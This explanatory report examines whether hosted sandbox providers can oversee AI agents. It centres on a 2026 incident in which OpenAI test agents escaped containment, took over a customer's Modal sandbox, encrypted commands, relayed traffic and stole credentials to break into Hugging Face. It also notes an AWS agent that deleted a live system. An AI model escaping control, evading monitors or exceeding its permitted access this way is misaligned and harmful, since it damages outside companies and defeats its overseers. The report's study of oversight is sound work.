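A sandbox can also contain this sort of attack. According to Martin, Microsoft found that the October LiteLLM malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine. On a developer's laptop, it could search for every password the developer had saved. In a sandbox with no stored secrets, it would have found almost nothing, and strict limits on outbound access could have stopped it from sending out anything it found.

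Cleaning up after a break-in might be harder for a sandbox provider than it was for CircleCI. CircleCI replaced its servers within hours because a build leaves behind little that anyone needs. Agents increasingly keep days of work in paused sandboxes, so the provider would have to either delete that work or let customers resume sandboxes that the intruder might have altered.

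## What part did a hosted sandbox play in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's test environment. They then took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandbox gave them a computer outside OpenAI's control. Modal, OpenAI and Hugging Face all say that the agents did not compromise Modal's platform. The agents didn't need to, because the customer's application ran code for anyone who sent it.

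OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and searched for them there. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. METR's review found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

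### The order of events and disclosures

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity by agents, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 9 | Agents start running commands in the sandbox on Modal |
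| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that the agents were its own |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
| July 28 | Modal confirms that the agents used a customer's sandbox |

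Modal's role was the last to become public. Hugging Face mentioned a sandbox on another company's infrastructure in its timeline, and Seetharaman, Satter and Cai, reporting for Reuters, were the first to name Modal. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the connection but said the fault was in the customer's code. In an update the same day, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had entered four accounts on four outside services, one of which they had used to relay traffic. It did not name the services.

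Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face changed its post on July 29 to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal. That day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who tied the sandbox to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Hugging Face issued another correction on July 30. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the correction stated that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym, with a public entry point that the original software doesn't have. None of these accounts identifies the customer.

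It is also slightly unclear how the agents got in. A document from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, lists the sandbox among accounts that the agents entered with exposed credentials. Modal and OpenAI both describe an endpoint, an address at which a program accepts requests, that required no authentication. Yet OpenAI's chronology also mentions a key for the same application. Bubna added, in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, that the customer's code had a vulnerability. The endpoint could have lacked authentication and the code could also have been vulnerable, because an application can be designed to let strangers run code and still give them more control than its owner intended.

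### What the agents did there

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the attack, which describes the sandbox as the agents' base for the entire campaign. They sent commands from it, kept material there and used it to reach the internet. The sandbox had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal systems, so the agents first got in through a service that processes datasets uploaded by the public. According to OpenAI's report, they used stolen credentials late on July 12 to connect the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, and copied source code over that connection within hours.

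The agents also used routes other than the sandbox. They stored files in an account at another company, passed requests through public web tools and relayed traffic through third-party software that OpenAI hosted. They downloaded one large private file to the sandbox and, a few hours later, downloaded it again to OpenAI's environment without using the sandbox. Closing the sandbox would probably have slowed them down, but they might well have continued from somewhere else.

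### Who could have noticed

Four parties each controlled part of the path.

| Party | What it controlled | What it is on record as noticing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The test, the models and the environment they started in | Warning signs on June 27 and July 5, and an alert on July 19 |
| Modal's customer | The application and who could reach it | Nothing |
| Modal | The platform, the isolation between tenants and the security settings on offer | Nothing before or during the intrusion |
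| Hugging Face | Its own systems and credentials | The intrusion itself |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses AI models to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. The agents had spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend response was slower than it wanted.

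Hugging Face's investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox on Modal. These logs were the main record of the attack, and the investigators used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. They had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines.

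OpenAI had the earliest warnings. The alert of June 27 led its staff to the right test, but they let it continue. On July 5 they found evidence that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service and shut that service down, but the tests resumed two days later. The alert of July 19 concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. The link emerged the next day, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in.

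OpenAI now has a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, and believes the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

There is no public evidence that Modal noticed the agents or stopped them. Modal does not say in its statements when it learned of the misuse, whether any alert went off or whether it shut the sandbox down, and OpenAI's report doesn't include these details either. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, is unlikely to include them. OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, and their report concentrates on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Modal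 may still have noticed something or acted without disclosing it.

### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies usually divide security duties with their customers under what is called shared responsibility. The provider protects the machines, the control plane and the boundary between tenants. The customer decides what to run, who can access it and what it can connect to.

Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* applies this division to the case. The agents ran their code inside the customer's own container, and no other customer's work was involved. Modal does not open sandboxes to unauthenticated traffic by default, but customers can. It advises them to require authentication on anything public, accept connections only from approved addresses and limit outbound access. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* also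 attributes the exposure to the customer's configuration.

If this account is accurate, Modal did what a provider normally promises. Isolation protects other tenants from what happens in one sandbox, but it doesn't protect the rest of the internet from a sandbox that can connect outward. A provider can therefore keep every promise to its customers while someone uses its machines to attack an outsider. Hugging Face suffered the damage here, and it had no say in how Modal's customer set up the application.

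Responsibility for outbound access is less clear. The customer had to open the sandbox to incoming connections, but Modal allows outbound access by default, so its advice to limit that access asks customers to change Modal's own default. Nobody has published this customer's settings, though the agents could evidently reach many other services from the sandbox.

Dubach proposes assigning controls by ownership. Whoever runs a test would control the model and its starting environment, infrastructure providers would control isolation within their services, and an affected company would control its own detection. Each would keep logs that help the others reconstruct events. The proposal is sensible, but it assigns no controls to Modal's customer, who left the sandbox open but ran neither the test nor the platform.

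The customer's mistake also doesn't excuse OpenAI, whose agents broke in. Schneier, a security writer, asks why the US government hasn't charged OpenAI under its main computer-crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

### Could a provider fairly have policed this?

The case for treating the episode purely as customer error rests on the application's purpose, which was to compile and run code from strangers, as websites that teach programming or grade exercises also do. Modal could not ban such applications without losing legitimate customers, and an attacking agent's commands would have arrived in the same way as everyone else's. Reading the commands would not have helped much, because the agents had encrypted many of them, and Hugging Face needed an AI model to decipher most of those afterwards. Customers would also have good reason to object if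 Modal inspected all their code to guard against one customer's carelessness.

The customer made the error, but Modal may still have had fair ways to reduce the risk. A provider can check some settings without reading any code. Modal could test whether a customer's endpoint answers requests from strangers, and warn the customer if it does. Some warnings would be wrong, because an application may check its users in ways that an outside test misses, and some customers want their endpoints open. Modal could also ask customers who open a sandbox to the public to list the outside addresses it needs. A program that grades code rarely needs to contact the whole internet, and a short list would have made the sandbox much less useful as a base for the intrusion.

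### Are self-run environments any safer?

OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, and the containment failed there. The agents got out through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software packages. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames a lack of basic systems engineering more than the models' motives, and argues that the record of an agent's actions should be kept where the agent can't change it. After the incident, OpenAI required research workloads of this kind to run in microVMs, a form of isolation that E2B already rents to its customers.

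The agents worked hard to escape OpenAI's environment because it blocked their access to the internet. In the sandbox on Modal they already had internet access, so they had little reason to attack the isolation, and none of the companies describes them trying. The incident therefore doesn't show that Modal's sandboxes are stronger than OpenAI's environment. A hosted environment with the same package service, models and missing safeguards might have failed too.

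OpenAI ran its own environment, so it could stop the agents without asking anyone. Its staff began shutting down the active tests about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert and had blocked new ones by the next day. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model. It could also have stepped in on June 27 but chose to carry on, and because it ran the environment itself, no outside company was in a position to question that decision.

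### Was it a missed chance for oversight?

The agents had access to the sandbox for about two days before they entered Hugging Face's systems, and for about two more before Hugging Face shut them out. Modal could in principle have cut them off at any point, but it would have needed a reason to be suspicious. At first the agents' activity would have looked ordinary, because the application was built to run strangers' code and AI developers routinely connect to Hugging Face. It is much more unusual for a sandbox to join another company's private network, but this happened only on the last night, and it is not publicly known whether Modal's systems recorded it.

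The week after the intrusion is better evidence that oversight failed. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on July 13, but it did not know whose they were, and OpenAI took until July 20 to work it out. Meanwhile OpenAI's tests continued. On July 19 agents used material left over from the earlier attacks to regain administrator access to one of its internal services, then took control of part of its cloud systems. Identifying who was behind the attack sooner might have prevented that.

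If Modal had kept a record of where the commands to the sandbox came from, that record might have led to OpenAI within days, although the agents' use of relays could have hidden the source. Hugging Face also had evidence pointing to OpenAI. When the two companies compared their evidence on July 20, Hugging Face's included the name of an OpenAI server. The published accounts do not include when Hugging Face found that name, whether it asked Modal for records, or whether Modal offered any.

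## What can a provider see, and what can it stop?

Execution providers hold a lot of information that could help trace an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and they can stop almost any sandbox within seconds, but they usually can't tell which ones to stop. This makes them more useful for investigating an attack that someone has already noticed than for finding one among millions of ordinary sessions.

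Researchers who want governments to supervise AI through these providers treat them as an oversight chokepoint, a point that most activity must pass through and where someone can observe or stop it. The idea predates hosted sandboxes for agents, and its first proponents were thinking of much larger machines.

### From training runs to agents

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks already check customers for money laundering and airlines check passengers' identities. A cloud company would have four roles. As a securer, it would protect AI models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it would record who used its machines and how much. As a verifier, it would check whether customers' reports about their work were true. As an enforcer, it would restrict or cut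 off customers who broke the rules.

The proposal covered only the most advanced AI models, which developers trained on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can supply that many chips and few customers can afford them, so a cloud company could ignore nearly all its other customers. A sandbox provider can't narrow its search this way, because the shop owner's script and a script that steals passwords both need very little computing power.

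Heim and colleagues also rated closing an account "highly feasible", but said a cloud company could not stop a particular AI model without seeing the customer's code or data. This difference matters even more for sandboxes, because one account may run thousands of agents for thousands of people.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare attempts to make agents themselves safer to driving lessons, and argue that agents also need an equivalent of traffic lights and speed cameras. These outside systems would link an agent's actions to a person or company, shape its dealings with others, and help people report or reverse harm. The paper's definition of agent infrastructure excludes the cloud computers that agents run on, though Chan and colleagues expect the new systems to build on them. Applying the argument to execution providers therefore extends it, but the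 extension is natural because every hosted sandbox already has a paying account behind it. That account identifies the provider's customer, who may not be the person giving the agent instructions.

In a 2026 paper, Ansari rated twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them. That readiness assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that users have low or medium ability. None of the twenty was adequate against a company with a state's resources. However, controls outside the model, such as a sandbox provider's, can survive retraining meant to remove the model's safeguards.

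Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* about how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, and favour a different chokepoint, the network traffic to companies that host AI models. An agent can change sandboxes, but if it depends on a leading hosted model, it has to contact one of a few companies each time it reasons.

### What a provider can see

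Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial cloud companies and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. The table adapts their findings about what these companies know. Heim and colleagues studied large AI workloads, but sandbox providers have the same billing and maintenance needs.

| Information | Why a provider has it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email, payment details and internet address | Billing and preventing fraud | Customers can fake much of it |
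| Which machines a customer used, and for how long | Billing | Very hard to fake |
| Processor, memory and network use | Maintenance | Customers can disguise it, usually by wasting computing power |
| Code and data | Providers do not normally inspect it | Would reveal the most, but encryption can hide it |

A provider that enforces a list of permitted destinations has to check each connection against it, so it can see where a sandbox connects. It might see the shop owner's sandbox contact the Python Package Index and then the shop's database. Encryption would normally hide the contents of those connections, and an agent that sends its traffic through a relay hides the final destination too.

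Identity checks can be light. E2B's *Terms of Service* (2024) require an account linked to GitHub, with an email address, a username and a password. Its *Privacy Policy* says the company may also ask for financial information before an order. These details help trace an ordinary customer, but they don't prove who is using the account, and if an intruder has stolen it, they identify the victim instead.

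Even when a provider has a customer's correct name, that customer may not be the person who asked for a sandbox, because many customers are software companies with users of their own. Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) forbids customers to give outsiders direct access to the service, so someone who uses a product built on Modal deals with the product's maker rather than with Modal. Modal may know that the maker's account started 10,000 sandboxes on a given day without knowing which users asked for them.

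The sandbox provider also doesn't normally know the agent's task, because the sandbox receives only commands. A command to copy a customer database looks the same whether the user asked for a backup or the agent is stealing the data. The model provider, by contrast, can read the instructions and the model's reasoning, but it knows what a script did only from what the agent software reports back.

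The user is best placed to compare the task with the result. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent products and recommended rules about what such products show their users. One rule would require products to show the sandbox's condition, including any sign that activity had leaked out of it. Few products do this now. This would help only if someone detected the leak and the user paid attention.

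### Logs and promises of privacy

A provider can review past activity only for as long as it keeps the records. Modal keeps sandbox logs for one day on its Starter plan, 30 days on its Team plan, and a period the customer chooses on its Enterprise plan. It keeps metadata, such as records of which containers an account ran, for as long as the account exists. It keeps snapshots of a sandbox's memory for seven days. An investigator looking into a Starter customer's sandbox a week after it ran could therefore learn that it had existed but might find no log of what it did.

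Modal also removed privacy promises from its security page between June and late November 2026. It had promised that it would "never access or use" customers' source code or stored data, and that it would open logs and metadata only with a customer's permission. Modal may simply have rewritten the page, and the removal does not show that its staff now read customers' code. Its contract still commits it to measures that keep staff from accessing customer data except to provide the service, to deal with service or technical problems, or with written permission. It is unclear whether a search for harmful agents would fit any of these exceptions.

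Of the other two providers, Daytona may use customers' code and data only to provide the service to them, under its *Terms of Service* (2025). E2B's broader licence also covers "generally operating our business", which might leave more room for security checks.

Large clouds offer confidential computing, which lets customers keep data hidden from the cloud company's own staff. The processor protects the data even while a program is using it. A bank might want to run its agents this way. If a criminal did the same, the provider would have to rely on billing records, resource use and network traffic to detect misuse.

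### What a provider can stop

A provider can refuse an account, limit what a sandbox may use or contact, pause it, preserve its contents as evidence, or shut it down permanently. Pausing is often the best first step because it stops the code without destroying it, so the customer can resume the work if the alarm turns out to be false. E2B's programming interface includes commands to fetch a sandbox's logs, resume a paused sandbox and delete one. These commands are for customers, but a company that runs the control plane can presumably do the same.

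Permanent shutdown can hinder an investigation. E2B's default timer would delete the evidence along with the sandbox, and Modal deletes a customer's account within 60 days of the contract's end. A provider that suspects an attack would need to copy the evidence before its normal clean-up begins.

The contracts give all three companies wide powers to suspend customers.

| Provider | Grounds for suspension | Warning to the customer |
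|---|---|---|
| Modal | Suspension is reasonably necessary to enforce the agreement | Required, with a chance to fix the problem, except in an emergency |
| E2B | "for any or no reason", including a government agency's request or a security risk to outsiders | Optional |
| Daytona | A reasonable belief that the customer broke the usage rules, a security risk, a legal requirement or an unpaid bill | Daytona may suspend immediately |

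Any of the three providers could have closed the account of a customer whose sandbox was attacking another company, but their suspension clauses do not require them to look for such attacks, act on them or preserve evidence. Modal makes customers responsible for restricting untrusted code's outbound access and setting its time limits. It disclaims any obligation to monitor whether customers comply with privacy law.

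Suspending an account is also a blunt measure when one customer runs many agents. If one user misuses a popular coding product, suspending the product's account would stop every other user's work. The provider could delete a single sandbox instead, but only if it or the product's maker could identify the right one.

These powers make a provider an effective chokepoint only if most of the relevant activity passes through it, harmful use looks different from harmless use, someone acts in time, and users find it hard to leave.

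### Does most agent activity pass through?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of agents' code that runs in hosted sandboxes. Some of it runs on laptops, company servers and large customers' own platforms. With dozens of providers in the market, no single one sees most of the hosted activity. A government would have to reach all of them to oversee hosted activity, and would still miss everything that runs elsewhere.

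Companies that run AI models are probably harder to bypass than sandbox providers, which makes them a better chokepoint. Almost any computer can run a short Python script, but the strongest models need expensive hardware, and their makers often don't release them for others to run. An agent on a laptop may therefore still send every step of its reasoning to a model provider. But agents can bypass model providers too if their operators run openly available models themselves.

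Sandbox providers can still supply information that model providers lack. A script may keep running after it stops calling a model, and the sandbox provider can see its network connections and shut it down. Bollinger and colleagues assess how well outsiders can detect an AI system making unexpected connections or copying itself to other machines. They rate this ability as low, but as high if regulators can get companies' private records. They note that the companies with this information are not the ones looking for dangerous AI behaviour.

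Hosted sandboxes fall well short of this condition for agents in general. They do better for businesses that rent sandboxes to avoid running their own, and those businesses' agents can also cause accidents.

### Can a provider tell harmful use apart?

Modal's agreement bans cryptocurrency mining and denial-of-service attacks, and a provider could often spot both without reading any code. Mining tends to keep processors busy for long periods, and a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests, produces a lot of outgoing traffic.

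Other harmful actions look like ordinary work. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AWS coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. An agent with permission to manage a system can do this with normal administrative commands, so a provider watching from outside might have seen nothing wrong.

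The experts in that study thought the best warning signs were an agent doing far more than its task required or using highly sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. A sandbox provider can't easily check for either without knowing the task. It can see nonstop activity at a speed no person could match, but that sign has a low value in the study. The sign would be even less useful in sandboxes, where most legitimate agents work that way.

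The problem is worse because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose customers run 100 million sandbox sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others.

- Of the 100 harmful sessions, it flags 100 × 0.99 = 99.
- Of the 99,999,900 harmless sessions, it flags 99,999,900 × 0.001, or about 100,000.
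- The chance that a flagged session is harmful is 99 ÷ (99 + 100,000), or about 0.1 per cent.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine, even though the detector is very accurate in the everyday sense. E2B has started roughly two billion sandboxes in the past six months, a rate of 100 million about every nine days. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, a company of that size would need more than 200 people checking alarms for eight hours a day. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in a million.

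The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has published the true rate of harmful sessions. Real detectors may well be less accurate. Heim and colleagues cite a program that identified types of AI workload from their hardware use with 95 per cent accuracy, and they warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. An error rate of 5 per cent across 100 million sessions would produce about five million false alarms.

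A detector is much more useful when the provider can first narrow down which sessions to check. Suppose a company reports an attack from a particular internet address, and the provider finds that 1,000 sessions used that address at the time, one of them harmful. The same detector would almost certainly flag the harmful session and would wrongly flag about one other. Roughly half its alarms would be genuine, because the provider has already used the complaint to rule out nearly all the innocent sessions. This works only if the provider keeps records of which sandbox used which address and receives the complaint before deleting them.

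The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the provider responds. Asking a customer to confirm an unusual connection might be tolerable even if most requests prove unnecessary, but closing 100,000 legitimate sessions would not be, especially if some belonged to hospitals.

### Can anyone act in time?

A provider can delete a sandbox in seconds, but deciding whether to do so can take much longer. A session that lasts E2B's default five minutes may finish before a person reads the alarm it triggered. An automatic system could respond sooner, but it would also act on false alarms.

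In longer attacks, such as those on Hugging Face and Railway, a provider that misses the beginning can still prevent much of the damage.

The contract can also delay suspension. Modal has to warn a customer and allow time to fix the problem before suspending them, except in an emergency. This protects customers who make honest mistakes, but it would give a dishonest customer time to move the agent or delete evidence. An active attack would presumably count as an emergency, if Modal recognised it as one. E2B and Daytona can suspend a customer without waiting. None of these powers helps much while the provider's control plane is down.

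### How hard is it to leave?

Saved work makes it harder for legitimate customers to leave a provider, but someone with a single harmful script can move it to another provider in minutes. A banned user could also return under another name. Chan and colleagues warn about people who create many false identities to undermine a network, and requiring only an email address and a GitHub login to open an account does little to prevent this.

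Heim and colleagues considered a similar problem with large training runs, which a developer could split among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. They argued that the next generation of models would need so much computing power that the developer would have to use more than ten companies, which would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. This argument doesn't apply to sandboxes, because an agent's task may fit on one cheap machine.

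Users can also move to a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the one that coordinates anti-money-laundering rules, and they discuss selling advanced AI chips only to countries that join. The chip restriction would do little to limit access to sandboxes, because most can run on ordinary processors.

The best reply to the problem of displacement is that many harmful agents may belong to people who aren't trying to hide. A business whose agent is deleting the wrong files, or a customer who has accidentally left a sandbox open to the internet, has no reason to leave the provider and would probably welcome a warning. Checks could also make it harder for an escaped agent to rent a new machine, because it would need an account and a way to pay. It might steal both, but someone else might notice the theft.

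Oversight through sandbox providers therefore works better against accidents and careless misuse than against determined attackers. Strict checks could even make accidents harder to see, if they led ordinary customers to run their agents on private machines, where no provider keeps a record.

### What customers would lose in privacy

A sandbox may contain medical records, unpublished software or a journalist's notes. If providers inspected everything to find a few harmful sessions, nearly all the people whose files they read would have done nothing wrong. Ansari points out that monitoring how people use AI models intrudes on their privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does.

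Providers could intrude less by routinely monitoring only billing records, resource use and network destinations, and examining files only when they have a specific reason. But even this data can suggest what a customer is working on, as regular connections to a cancer clinic's database would. This data is also less informative than the code itself, so a provider that relied on it would have more false alarms and more reason to ask to see the customer's files.

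Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines what American law might allow the government to require of providers. Requiring them to report objective measurements, such as computing power used or the length of a training run, would probably be lawful. Forcing a provider to open data that a customer had encrypted might be an unconstitutional search, and forcing it to build a tool to break the encryption might violate its freedom of speech. Lu also distinguishes measurements from judgements. A duty to report any agent that seemed dangerous would therefore be more open to legal challenge than a duty to report how long a sandbox had run.

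Companies can search their own systems more freely than a government can. But according to Lu, a provider that inspects customers' data only because the government wants it to may count as the government's agent, and constitutional limits on searches would then apply. A provider with its own reason to look, such as preventing fraud, would be less likely to face those limits.

Governments already obtain a lot of data through cloud companies. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's report that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers might avoid American sandboxes if they expected similar orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of the person behind an agent and reveal it only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action. This would protect the person's name but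 not the contents of the sandbox.

### The power to exclude people

The power to stop dangerous agents also lets a provider stop harmless ones. E2B's terms let it suspend a customer at a government agency's request, without a court order, and it accepts no liability for ending a customer's access. Modal has to give more warning, but its list of prohibited content includes "false, misleading, or deceptive statements". Read literally, that would bar a researcher from analysing propaganda in a Modal sandbox. Modal may never enforce the rule that way, but a rule this broad gives a company an excuse to exclude someone for another reason.

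Mistakes can do similar damage. E2B recovered after GitHub accidentally suspended it, but a student with a free account might have more trouble getting a reply.

Commercial interests can also influence these decisions. E2B and Daytona forbid customers to use their services to build competing products, which gives them a reason unrelated to safety to remove some customers. AI laboratories that sell their own sandboxes have an incentive to keep their own agents running. Heim and colleagues warn that a company that develops AI and supplies the computers for it may have reason to file false reports, and they recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

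They also call for formal rules on when a provider may cut off access, with a process for appeals. Appeals would help with both mistakes and abuse, but would take staff and money. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements can keep smaller companies out of the market and give more power to the largest clouds.

For now, competition gives customers some protection, because a developer whom E2B bans can try Daytona or run E2B's open-source software on a private server. The operator of a harmful agent can do the same. Providers could make that harder by sharing a list of banned customers, but one mistaken entry could then shut an innocent developer out of every hosted sandbox.

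## Do the rules for critical third parties reach sandbox providers?

No sandbox specialist is on the UK's list of critical third parties, and none was on the EU's first list. A critical third party is a supplier that a government supervises directly because many regulated firms depend on it. Both regimes cover the large cloud companies that sandbox providers rent machines from. Their purpose is to keep banks, insurers and markets running, so they deal with sandboxes that stop working but hardly address agents that misbehave inside a working sandbox.

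### How the UK chooses suppliers

British banks have to manage the risks of using outside suppliers, but a bank cannot easily tell how many of its competitors rely on the same suppliers. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) argues that some suppliers become so important that no single firm can monitor or manage the risk they pose to the whole system.

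*Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 18* (2023) lets the finance ministry, HM Treasury, designate a supplier as a critical third party. It may do so only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury must consider how heavily essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what types of firms use them.

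Three regulators usually recommend the candidates: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. They first look at how many firms use a supplier and how important those firms are, then at what the services support. They also consider whether customers could switch in time, whether the alternatives have enough capacity, and whether the supplier has direct access to firms' data or other assets. A sandbox provider that holds a bank's paused agents and database passwords would raise concerns on several of these points.

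The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) explains that concentration can also arise indirectly, when the same company appears in many suppliers' supply chains. This would happen if ten sandbox providers all rented from one cloud.

HM Treasury takes about six months from the regulators' recommendation to decide whether to designate a supplier as a critical third party, according to its *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The supplier usually gets three of those months to respond. Parliament does not vote on the decision. The Treasury can also designate a supplier without a recommendation, and it can remove a supplier from the list.

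### The nine designated companies

The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and all applied to units of large cloud companies. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Treasury finding that more than 65 per cent of UK organisations rely on those four providers. The government announced five more designations on November 17, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

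| Designated company | Main business with financial firms | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud computing and databases | July 2026 |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Investment management software | November 2026 |
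| Bloomberg L.P. | Financial data and trading tools | November 2026 |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payment software | November 2026 |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Processing of trades and investor records | November 2026 |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payment processing | November 2026 |

The second group is more relevant to sandbox providers because it includes Form3, a payments specialist far smaller than Google. A company can therefore qualify without being a giant, though it must provide something that the financial system cannot easily go without. The government expects the list to stay short, but the law sets no maximum. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said that ministers may need to consider specific AI firms as well, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

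Nearly all the rules for a designated company apply only to its "systemic" services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regulators tell each company which of its services they regard as systemic. Google's designation therefore does not automatically bring the sandboxes it sells through Cloud Run under these rules.

### What a designated supplier has to do

The PRA Rulebook's *Critical Third Parties* sets out the duties, and the other two regulators have issued rules with the same effect. Several of these duties address problems that have already occurred at sandbox providers.

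| Duty | What it could mean at a sandbox provider |
|---|---|
| Map the people, suppliers and technology behind each systemic service | Documenting that every region depends on one control plane or one password |
| Assess, test and approve changes before making them | Checking an update before it reaches all customers, since most recorded outages followed a change |
| Set a maximum tolerable level of disruption, and test against severe but plausible scenarios | Rehearsing the loss of the underlying cloud |
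| Report serious incidents to the regulators and affected firms | Telling banks the cause of an outage, if known, and the expected recovery time |
| Prepare for the service to end | Returning customers' files in a usable form, which could be hard for a paused sandbox's memory |

A supplier must send the regulators a first self-assessment within three months of designation, so the four cloud companies' assessments were due by October 13, 2026. Within 12 months it must map its dependencies and have a written plan for handling incidents, and it must rehearse the plan with some of its financial customers. The 12-month deadline for the cloud companies is July 2027.

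Suppliers report incidents in stages, starting with a first report as soon as practicable. The regulators set no fixed deadline for it because incidents vary in nature and complexity, but they want suppliers to put speed before detail if the two conflict. Suppliers then send an update after any significant change, and the regulators expect a final report, with root causes and remedies, within 30 working days of the problem's end. Google's London power failure in October 2026 came three months after Google was designated. If the failure seriously disrupted a systemic service, the final report would have been due around December 1. These reports go to the regulators and the affected financial firms, but the rules do not require the supplier to publish them, so a sandbox provider that rents from Google would not necessarily receive one.

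The regulators can investigate a designated supplier by demanding documents from it and its corporate group, commissioning reports from outside experts and, with a warrant, entering premises. They can also order the supplier to do something or to stop doing it. If the order is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system, a supplier that complies in good faith is immune from claims for damages.

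The regulators' powers to punish are weaker. They can publicly criticise a supplier that breaks the rules, put conditions on its services or ban it from serving financial firms. But they may impose conditions or a ban only if satisfied that doing so will not threaten the financial system. A ban is therefore harder to use against a cloud provider that banks depend on heavily. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) confirms, in reply to two respondents, that the regulators also cannot fine these suppliers.

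### The EU's version

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025, to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. It regulates how these firms use technology suppliers of every size, and it puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, jointly decide which suppliers are critical. Article 31 of DORA gives four criteria: the effect a large failure at the supplier would have on financial services, the importance of the firms that use it, how far their critical functions rely on it, and how easily they could replace it. The third criterion includes indirect reliance through subcontractors, so a cloud provider can count as critical partly because of banks that use it through another supplier.

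The authorities published their first list of 19 companies on November 18, 2025, and must update it every year. The first list included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg, IBM, SAP and the data-centre operator Equinix.

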